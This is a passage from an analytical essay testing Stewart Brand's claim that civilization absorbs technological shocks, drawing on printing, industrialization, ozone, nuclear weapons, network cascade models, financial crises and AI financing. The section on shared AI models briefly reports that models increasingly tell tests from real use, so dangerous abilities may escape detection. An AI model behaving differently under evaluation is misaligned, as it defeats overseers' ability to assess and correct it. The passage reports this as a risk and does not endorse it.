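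Critics called the idea of cultural lag subjective. The end of Ogburn's lag is a matter of record, but its beginning depends on his opinion of when the law ought to have changed. If we count from the 1880s, when Germany passed a compensation law, the American lag shrinks to about 30 years. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea lasted despite such criticism, attributes its appeal to the way it let social scientists criticize society while appearing to measure it objectively.

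Brand and Ogburn noticed much the same thing but judged it differently. Brand thinks it is the job of law and custom to change slowly, whereas Ogburn counted the people who died while they lagged behind. Ogburn also expected the problem to get worse. He thought material culture was growing faster and faster, so lags would pile up until people changed many laws and customs at once, perhaps in a revolution. Legal scholars now call a version of this lag the pacing problem.

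### Printing and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by the early 1450s, and by 1500 more than 200 European towns had presses. The Church had suppressed earlier reformers fairly effectively, and had burned the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus in 1415. After Martin Luther criticized the sale of indulgences in 1517, printers sold hundreds of thousands of copies of his writings within a few years, and the Church could no longer contain the argument.

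The shock first affected culture, the slowest human-made layer, and soon reached governance as princes and cities chose sides. Brand notes that Europe's most intractable wars have been religious. Up to 100,000 people died in the German Peasants' War of 1524–25. The French wars of religion, from 1562 to 1598, killed perhaps two to four million, and the Thirty Years' War, from 1618 to 1648, perhaps five to eight million, most of them through hunger and disease. Those who suffered were mostly peasants and townspeople, and members of whichever church was locally in the minority. The Peace of Westphalia gave the main churches of the Holy Roman Empire a fairly stable legal footing in 1648, 131 years after Luther's protest.

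It is uncertain how much of this was due to printing. Luther's movement also drew on resentment of Church taxes and on the ambitions of princes, and Hus's followers had fought a long religious war in Bohemia before anyone in Europe printed a book. But printing at least helped the quarrel spread, and, contrary to Brand's third premise, the disturbance did not shrink as it reached the slow layers.

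European civilization continued, but the western Church permanently lost its unity, so Europe both absorbed the shock of printing and was transformed by it. Europe needed more than a century to settle its quarrels over the press, even though the technology hardly changed in that time. A printer in 1790 still used a wooden hand press that Gutenberg would have recognized.

### British industrialization

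The Industrial Revolution is a closer parallel to runaway technology, because its gains helped pay for further gains. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared what British workers produced with what they earned. By his figures, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12% and didn't grow at all from 1800 to 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose another 90% and real wages rose 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

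Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose from about a fifth of national income in the late 18th century to over two fifths by the middle of the 19th. Most saving came from property owners, who put their profits into more machines, so low wages in one generation helped finance growth in the next. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to keep pace with output.

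This is positive feedback in commerce, and it levelled off. In Allen's figures, productivity (output for a given amount of labour, capital and land) grew 0.19% a year in the late 18th century, 0.69% after 1800, 0.94% after 1830 and 0.89% after 1860. This supports Brand's conclusion but not his fourth premise, because in Allen's model the loop stops when capital catches up, without any law or custom to stop it. Parliament limited factory hours for children in 1833 and for women and teenagers in 1847, but the model reproduces the turn in wages without those laws.

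Later data have made the pause look smaller. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's 46% by the same method and got 39%. Using newer estimates of output, he found that output per worker rose by 16% between 1770 and 1820 and the buying power of wages by 12%. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850.

Crafts also disagrees with Allen about who gained. Allen has labour's share of national income falling from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts has it rising to 60%. They differ because labour's share depends on wages relative to the price of what the country produces, and Allen didn't have a good yearly series of those prices. The prices of British products, especially cotton cloth, were falling relative to the prices of what workers bought, so a wage could buy little more food while costing the employer more in terms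 of cloth. On Crafts's figures, the rise in profits came mainly at the expense of landlords.

Crafts cites more optimistic series from other historians, in which real wages rise by 35% or 47% between 1780 and 1840, though he sees no good reason to prefer them. He also points out that Britain's population grew by 1.1% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as before. He estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so a small rise was quite a good result by comparison.

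Lifespan is another measure of harm besides wages, and historians also dispute whether it fell in the growing towns. *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* reports no evidence of a dramatic fall in urban life expectancy in the 1830s and 1840s. Deaths among small children did rise, but scarlet fever, which also killed children in the countryside, could explain the increase.

So the correction took about 60 years on Allen's account and less on Crafts's, and workers paid for at least part of it. Crafts's most important finding for Brand's claim is probably how slow the Industrial Revolution was. Output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770, a rate at which it would take about 175 years to double. Britain absorbed that change, but this is rather weak evidence of how a society would cope with a technology that doubled output in ten years.

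### Ozone and nuclear weapons

The protection of the ozone layer is the best of the four cases for slow institutions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

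Commerce was damaging nature here, and governance stopped it 13 years after the warning. The ozone layer is taking much longer to recover because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Chemical companies and their customers paid for the substitutes, while people exposed to the extra ultraviolet light developed additional skin cancers. Ogburn thought people could change their laws before harm arrived only with a very high degree of prediction and planning, and in this case they came fairly close to doing so.

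The institutions that phased out CFCs had advantages that may not recur. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Using CFCs also didn't help anyone invent better ones, so the problem grew only as fast as sales. The institutions were also lucky. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. In that case, he thought, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

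Luck mattered more with nuclear weapons. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. Later tests also harmed people who lived near the test sites. In 1954 an American test in the Marshall Islands exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963, but the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. About 12,000 remain, so the correction is still incomplete after more than 80 years.

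The layer involved was governance. States ordered and owned the weapons, so private firms didn't run ahead of them. The self-reinforcing loop ran between governments, not inside the technology, with each side building more because the other did. Tainter describes the same pattern among competing states in ancient Greece, China and the Maya lowlands. Each military advance provokes a countermeasure, so costs rise without making anyone safer, but no rival dares to withdraw. Brand's fourth premise places runaway loops in the fast layers, where slow layers can stop them. This loop started in a slow layer, and governments took four decades to reverse it.

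Individuals may have prevented a nuclear war several times. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to use it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, a training program fed a simulated Soviet attack into American warning computers. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. It would be generous to call these episodes examples of a civilization absorbing a shock, because no nuclear war took place.

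### What survival proves

Brand reasons from the fact that only civilizations that absorb shocks survive. An obvious objection is survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them had a fatal heart attack before turning 100, but this is little evidence about the diet's effects, because he chose them for having lived that long.

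Historians can correct for this bias because collapsed civilizations leave ruins. Tainter surveys 18 collapsed societies or groups of societies, and many of them had plenty of slow institutions. The western Roman Empire, for example, had an elaborate law code, old religious customs and a large bureaucracy. If both the societies that survived and those that collapsed had slow layers, then having them isn't enough, and Brand would need to show that the survivors' layers worked differently.

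A deeper version of the objection concerns catastrophes that leave nobody to study the ruins. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people will underestimate such risks if they rely on the historical record, because they can only look back from a world in which they survived. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe strikes in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share that had the catastrophe is:

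PQ / (1 - P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11, so the catastrophe is 5.5 times as likely as survivors would infer from their records. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues were thinking mainly of natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to nuclear war.

Thomas thinks this is mistaken. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

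Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two catastrophes, each of which had a 90% chance of killing everyone. They want to know whether the chance of a catastrophe in each period is 1/2 or 1/11, the frequency they observe. Their survival alone favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1, because people rarely survive 22 periods at the higher rate. Finding two catastrophes then shifts the odds back towards 1/2 by a factor of about 15, the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. The final odds are still about 5,000 to 1 in favour of 1/11, so counting past events gives the right answer.

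Thomas imagines a Martian who was never in danger and who studies the same history of Earth, to show that it makes no difference who does the counting. Unlike people on Earth, she could have found a fatal eruption in Earth's past. But she has essentially the same evidence as they do, so she should reach the same estimate. He expects one step to be controversial, because on some views finding out which person you are is evidence that the world contains fewer people, and a fatal eruption reduces the number of people who ever live. Thomas replies that we shouldn't have to solve that puzzle before we can reason about chances in the ordinary way. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple method is probably fine, though it acknowledges that many smart people accept the argument for the bias.

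Thomas's argument seems right, and it removes the most dramatic objection to Brand. A long history without a fatal catastrophe is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how long the history is and whether the danger has stayed the same. The world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk of such a war were 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been 93%. At 1% a year, it would still have been 46%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, although the two risks lead to very different chances of avoiding war over a few centuries. For a danger that arises from a new technology there is no record at all, and Thomas says at the outset that people then have little evidence to go on.

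### One civilization instead of many

Past collapses also left other regions intact, and those regions could help with recovery. After the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half kept Roman law, and scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad preserved Greek science and philosophy that western Europe later recovered. O'Neill's damaged patch of forest similarly regrows from seeds that arrive from elsewhere. Brand says civilization has continued without a gap, and that is partly because societies were far enough apart to escape each other's disasters. Until a few centuries ago, a disaster in Europe couldn't do much to the Maya or the Inca.

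Tainter adds that a society can collapse only in a power vacuum, because a strong neighbour will otherwise move in and govern the territory. Complex societies now occupy almost the whole world, so he thinks a failing country will end up with a foreign ruler, a foreign loan or a heavier tax burden. He concludes that no nation can collapse alone any more and that the next collapse will be global.

He was writing in 1988, when most countries had strong links to one of two power blocs, and he overstated the case. Somalia's central government fell in 1991 and the country had no working one for many years, yet no neighbour annexed it, so local collapse is evidently still possible. The more worrying half of his argument doesn't depend on that mistake. If rival states match one another's spending and technology, they may all exhaust themselves at about the same time, as he thinks the Maya cities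 did, leaving nobody to step in.

Brand argues that global civilization is robust because it is so complex. A complex world has many ways to do the same thing and can do things that no regional civilization could, such as finding dangerous asteroids and working out how to deflect them. The Montreal Protocol is probably a better example, since it needed governments, chemists and manufacturers on several continents.

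But in a later paper, Tainter (2006) writes that social complexity "both enhances and undermines sustainability", and that it often forces a society to find more energy. Brand's answer also works only if the alternatives don't fail together. Canadian wheat can make up for a bad harvest in India as long as the same cause hasn't ruined both crops. A technology that every country has adopted could fail in both places at once.

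## When disruption stays local and when it spreads

Brand's third premise is that the fast parts of a civilization take up shocks, so the damage stays where it starts. A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose each failure, of a bank or a power line for example, causes m further failures on average. Those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is:

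1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1/(1 - m)

This comes to 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit, and a real cascade stops only when nothing is left to break or somebody intervenes. Damage therefore stays local only if coupling is weak enough, and a system can look safe until shortly before the threshold. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

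A system can look safe after it has crossed the threshold. If m is 1.1 and the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution around that average, a third of first failures cause no others. About 82% of cascades die out without help, and the other 18% keep growing. A society in that position would probably see several cascades die out before it saw one that kept growing.

### Tight coupling and complexity

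In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why failures spread in some systems and not in others. The book grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which each fault was fairly minor. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They cut back the emergency water supply because they believed the reactor had too much water, and part of the core melted.

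Perrow thought two properties made such accidents likely. A system has interactive complexity if failures in separate parts can combine in ways that its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't quickly understand. It has tight coupling if its steps follow one another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can pause it or substitute something else. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because students can take another course if a professor falls ill. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in a nuclear plant, which has both properties. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

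He also argued that the people on the spot need freedom to improvise when failures combine unexpectedly, but need to follow central orders exactly when there is no time to think. He doubted that managers could run an organization both ways.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled yet have few serious accidents. The crews train constantly, keep backups and, in an emergency, let whoever knows most about the problem take charge. This is good evidence against Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable. But those crews had practised the same operations thousands of times, and people facing a new technology haven't had that practice.

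Perrow is relevant to Brand's premise mainly because he emphasizes time. A court can stop a company only if the court can act before the harm spreads, or if somebody has decided in advance what will happen when things go wrong.

### How more connections can stop a cascade

Perrow's two properties are hard to measure, but *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) uses a rule exact enough for calculation. Every member of a network starts "off" and switches "on" permanently once a certain fraction of its neighbours are on. Switching on might represent buying a new gadget, joining a riot or failing.

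If the fraction is 0.18, one neighbour is enough to sway a member with five neighbours (20%) but not a member with six (17%). Watts calls members vulnerable if one neighbour can sway them. A small shock can spread through a very large network only if vulnerable members form a connected cluster that runs through it.

His condition for this amounts to m = 1, where m is the average number of further vulnerable members that each one sets off. For a random network, his formula gives:

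| Average number of neighbours | m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

A failure can't spread far when members have one neighbour each, because the network has too few connections. When they have eight, most members have enough stable neighbours that one failure won't make them fail too. This is probably the best formal support for Brand's view, since it shows that extra connections can make a system more stable. A bank with 50 borrowers, for example, will usually survive a single default that could ruin a bank with two.

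However, networks near the model's upper boundary are dangerous. Watts simulated 1,000 random shocks to a network of 1,000 members with an average of 6.14 neighbours each. Only one set off a very large cascade, which reached almost the entire network, because links dense enough to stop most cascades also carry a big one everywhere. Nothing distinguished that shock from the others beforehand. Near the lower boundary, cascades come in all sizes, so people get some medium ones as a warning, but no medium ones occur near the upper boundary.

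Watts also found that large cascades become possible in more networks when members differ more in how easily they switch, but that random shocks are less likely to spread when members differ more in how many neighbours they have. Even so, in sparse networks a shock to the best-connected member is much more dangerous than one to an average member. Watts had no data on the sizes of real cascades, so he couldn't say which boundary any actual society was near. His model also leaves out repair, which is much of what institutions do after a shock.

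### Networks that depend on each other

Parts of a civilization also depend on one another for different things. A power station needs a communication network to control it, and the network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) analyzes how such dependence affects stability.

In their model, each node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and neither works without the other. Nodes work only if they belong to a large group that remains connected in both networks. When some nodes in A fail, their partners in B fail too. B then breaks into pieces, and the nodes in the smaller pieces stop working. Their partners in A then fail, which breaks A up further.

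In a random network where each node has four links on average, a large connected group survives until about 75% of the nodes have failed at random, shrinking gradually towards nothing. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse when only about 39% of the nodes in one of them have failed at random. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to essentially zero. Hubs, the nodes with far more links than most, hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. They offer less protection in a pair of interdependent networks, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

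This result assumes complete dependence. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed later in 2010 that if few enough nodes need a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again. Brand's "loose links", such as a backup generator at a communication centre, therefore offer real protection. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (2018) notes that dependence can make networks work better as well as making them more vulnerable.

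Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003. At 3:01 a.m., a power line over the Lukmanier pass in Switzerland touched a tree. The line was carrying only 86% of its capacity, and a Hong Kong government paper mentions poor tree clearance as a possible cause. The line's load moved to other lines. At 3:11 the Swiss operator phoned the Italian one, and ten minutes later Italy cut its imports by about 300 megawatts, which was too little. According to UCTE, the association of European grid operators, a second line overheated, probably sagged, and hit another tree at 3:25. The remaining lines into Italy then shut off automatically almost at once. Swissinfo reported that about 55 million people lost power, some for up to 18 hours.

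The mathematics of abrupt collapse is sound, but its best-known example, the Italian blackout, is weaker evidence than it looks. Buldyrev and colleagues say that failing power stations brought down internet nodes, which brought down more power stations. But overloaded lines and automatic switches are enough to explain how Italy lost its connection to the rest of Europe. The team's map of the country also links each server to the nearest power station, which is a guess about what depended on what. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) accepts that the two networks brought each other down, and calculates how many parts of Italy's real network would have to fail before the whole network did. It finds the network robust to total failure, although some parts are very vulnerable.

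The blackout also shows how engineers contain a cascade. It stopped near the Italian border because the switches that disconnected Italy also protected the other countries. In *After the Italian nation-wide black-out on 28 September 2003*, UCTE says that operators in those countries followed its rules and immediately reduced generation by about 3,500 megawatts, because Italy was no longer taking that power. Engineers had designed the links to disconnect under strain, and a society has few links of that kind. Even with them, the damage within Italy was national rather than local.

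### Does complexity make a system robust?

*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), by the physicist and ecologist Robert May, showed that complexity alone could make a system less robust. Many ecologists used to think that complexity made forests and lakes more robust, and Brand's 2024 essay makes the same argument about global civilization.

May imagined a system of S parts. Left alone, each part returns to its normal state after a small disturbance, at a rate we can call 1. A fraction C of all possible links between the parts exist, chosen at random. Each link pushes at random in either direction, with typical strength s. If S is large, the system almost certainly returns to normal when

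s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't when the left side is above 1. With 100 parts and a strength of 0.3, the left side is 0.95 if a tenth of the possible links exist and 1.34 if a fifth of them do. Doubling the number of links thus makes a stable system unstable, though no part of it has changed.

The quantity SC is roughly the number of links each part has, which is 10 in the stable case and 20 in the unstable one. The square root appears because random pushes partly cancel. A system with a million parts is as stable as one with 100 if each part still has ten links of the same strength. By May's result, adding countries and companies doesn't in itself make the world less stable, but giving each of them more links, or stronger ones, may.

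The usual reply is that real systems aren't random, as May himself knew. The ecologists Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012) that a system is stable much more easily if every link joins a predator to its prey, so that one side gains and the other loses. In the example with 20 links per part, the figure falls from 1.34 to about 0.49 if the strengths follow a bell curve. If every link helps both sides instead, the figure is about 2.4 even with ten links per part, far above the limit.

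When an industry's growth brings tighter rules and those rules slow the industry, the two are linked by negative feedback, like prey and predator. This feedback helps stabilize the system, while companies that raise one another's profits help destabilize it. Brand could therefore be right about a complex civilization in which regulators keep up with industries, but wrong about an equally complex one in which companies mostly boost each other.

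Another reply is that a system can be divided into modules with only weak links between them, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. May suggested that such modules could help. They don't reduce the number of links per part, so a module can still become unstable, but the instability then stays mostly inside it. In *Compartmentalization increases food-web persistence* (2011), Daniel Stouffer and Jordi Bascompte found that compartments in model food webs slowed the spread of extinctions and let more species survive.

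May's condition also covers only small disturbances and a return to the same state. A society that fails it might settle into a different state and keep feeding people. The condition is still a serious problem for Brand's sentence, because it means complexity can't be the reason a civilization is robust. The reason would have to be a particular arrangement of the links.

### A crash that lasted minutes

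Financial markets are useful for studying real cascades because investigators can reconstruct them almost second by second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, an event traders called the Flash Crash.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the two main American market regulators, describes that day's crash. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch,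 these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The fall spread from futures to ordinary shares as buyers withdrew. The Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes and at its lowest was roughly 9% below the previous day's close. A few shares sold for a cent. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and futures prices began to rise. Most shares had recovered by about 3 p.m., the Dow closed about 3% down, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. People still argue about the cause, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders.

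After the crash of 1987, regulators introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall. But these applied only if the Dow fell 10%, so they weren't triggered that afternoon. Within about five weeks, regulators approved five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced these with limits on how far a share's price could move, and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to 7%. Exchanges halted all trading under the new rules four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

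This is strong but limited support for Brand. Regulators work over weeks and years, but their rule can stop a computer within moments because they decided in advance what would trigger it. A slow institution can restrain something much faster than itself if it can foresee what form the trouble will take. But on 24 August 2015 the new rules triggered almost 1,300 pauses, which made it hard for traders to value funds that held the paused shares.

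### A crisis that lasted years

The financial crisis of 2008 also began with a fairly small loss. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve at the time, later told students that if every American subprime mortgage (a home loan to a risky borrower) had been worthless, the loss would have been about the size of one bad day on the stock market. Shareholders can absorb a loss of that size, but the mortgage losses spread because the institutions holding the mortgages had borrowed heavily, often for only a day or a few weeks at a time.

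If a bank has $30 billion of assets and $1 billion of its own money, a 1% fall in the value of its assets loses it $300 million and leaves it with $700 million. To return to a ratio of 30 to 1, it must sell about $8.7 billion of assets, or 29% of what it holds. Its sales lower the value of similar assets at every other bank, so those banks have to sell too. Several large investment banks had ratios close to this one.

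Banks had packaged the mortgages into securities and sold them around the world, so nobody knew who would lose money, and fear spread faster than the losses. In August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it couldn't value what they held, and banks sharply cut their lending to each other. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The next day, a money market fund with $785 million of Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar, and investors took about $300 billion out of similar funds within roughly a week. That day, the US government also agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed other firms' mortgage securities. Iceland's three largest banks failed within a few days in October.

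The damage then reached people who had never heard of these securities. American unemployment rose from 5% at the end of 2007 to 10% in October 2009, and the volume of world trade fell by about 12% in 2009. Governments and central banks eventually stopped the panic by guaranteeing money market funds, putting public money into banks, and lending dollars to foreign central banks. The US Congress alone authorized $700 billion.

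A pause worked in the Flash Crash because the companies were still worth about as much as they had been that morning, and buyers only needed time to notice. The losses in the 2007–08 financial crisis were real, and a circuit breaker can't make an insolvent bank solvent. Nobody could locate the losses, so pauses such as BNP Paribas's made lenders more afraid.

The world absorbed the financial crisis in the sense that it kept its main functions. But the crisis contradicted the third premise, that fast layers take up a shock so that slow ones needn't respond. Losses spread from commerce to governance, and some states then fell into crisis too. Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts in September 2008 and needed rescue loans itself by November 2010.

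### Shared AI models

AI adds a way for trouble to appear in many places without a cascade. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. A few companies make the most capable models, and many other businesses build their services on them. A flaw in one model may therefore appear in every service that relies on it, even if those services have no links with one another.

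Suppose ten banks each use their own model to judge loans, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault. The chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in 20. The average number of banks in trouble is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who checks the banks one at a time would see no difference. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, from April 2025, warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend to the wrong people. It adds that a system can be at risk even when each firm manages its own risks well.

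Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, fewer than 1% of the world's total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next few days. Most services returned within days, so institutions absorbed the failure, but recovery depended on people who could still fix the machines without the software.

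Customers can depend less on one AI company by keeping a second supplier ready, and the leading models are similar enough to make that practical. But similar models can also share faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared many models and found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Testing may not catch these shared faults. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

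AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also bring back Perrow's problem. If one company's agent orders goods from another's, and both act before any person reads the exchange, the coupling is tight and the interactions are hard to foresee. A company can loosen the coupling by having a person approve each order, but then it loses much of the speed it was paying for.

### Borrowing for AI

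AI financing is a more familiar route for contagion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes it as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says it makes stress more likely to spread from one area to another. For example, a chipmaker might invest in an AI company or guarantee its debts, and the AI company then spends the money on chips. This raises the chipmaker's sales and share price, so it can afford to support more customers. Each company's success makes the other look stronger, but each would also suffer if the other failed. In May's terms, this kind of link helps both sides and makes the system less stable.

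Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the Bank put the AI-related exposure of the hyperscalers, the few companies with the biggest data centres, at more than $4 trillion. They had sold over $300 billion of bonds during the year and had arranged billions more in debt that stayed off their balance sheets. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the whole sector was issuing more debt in a year than most governments borrow.

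The aftermath of the internet boom shows why debt matters. The Nasdaq index of mainly technology shares fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the American recession of 2001 was short and mild, and no major bank failed. Shareholders had supplied much of the money, so they took the losses, and few had to sell other assets to repay a loan. AI companies have also paid for much of their building out of profits, but this is changing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cites industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure will exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

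Losses on AI could also reach investors who never lent to a data centre. In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England warned that hedge funds had borrowed much more to buy shares. A fall in AI shares could force them to sell government bonds, or leave the banks that finance them with losses. *ECB varuje před riziky mimo bankovní sektor. Kudy se můžou šířit?* (2026), an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports European Central Bank figures showing that American technology and AI companies make up between 16% and 26% of the shares owned by some non-bank investors in the euro area.

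The sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 was a partial test of whether disruption spreads. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*. Major share indices were down only about 4% to 6% over three months, according to another Reuters account of the Bank's November report. The Bank found that some markets had amplified their own falls but that little had spread from one market to another.

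This contrast probably reflects some damping, but part of it is arithmetic, because the broad indices include the AI companies. If those companies made up a third of an index and lost 15% while everything else stayed level, the index would fall by 5%. The better evidence of containment is that the Bank saw few spillovers between markets and judged British banks resilient.

It is too early to conclude much from that. In May 2007, Bernanke said he expected no significant spillovers from subprime mortgages to the wider economy or the financial system. American share prices reached a record that October, but Lehman failed 16 months after he spoke. The autumn's fall in share prices has tested whether shareholders can bear a loss, and they usually can. There hasn't yet been a test of what happens if a large AI borrower can't repay its debts, or if lenders refuse to renew them. Bloomberg notes that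 some private credit funds had already become more selective about AI projects, which could be ordinary caution or the beginning of that test.

Even a sharp fall in AI shares might do less damage than the 2008 financial crisis. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank's July estimate that such a fall could reduce British output by up to 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 6% in that crisis. Banks also hold more capital than they did then, because regulators required it after 2008. But on the day it published its November warning, the Bank set out plans to let some British lenders hold less capital.

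A financial crash would also reduce the money available for new chips and data centres, so it could slow AI down while spreading losses to people who had nothing to do with it.

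## Slow adoption as a brake on AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think slow adoption is already acting as a brake on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organizations need that long to change how they work. They expect the change to be large, and compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI normal because they expect it to spread as gradually as those technologies did and to remain a tool that people control.

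This is probably the best modern case for Brand's second and fourth premises, that the slow parts of a civilization constrain the fast ones and stop runaway loops. The fast part here is AI research, and the slow parts are workplaces, professions and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor list the limits that would stop a runaway technology, which Brand left vague.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

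Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from the laboratory to the wider economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, which learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor that drafts parts of a program. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through a society, which may require new kinds of firm, new customs and new laws. Later stages also affect earlier ones, because developers learn what to improve by watching people use their products.

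Even invention has a limit, since researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, which today's AI relies on.

Innovation takes longer because a system can be capable without being dependable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, considers an AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks. If it always fails on the same 30%, a company can safely give it the rest, but if it might fail on any task, somebody has to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. The team also found that, across models three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

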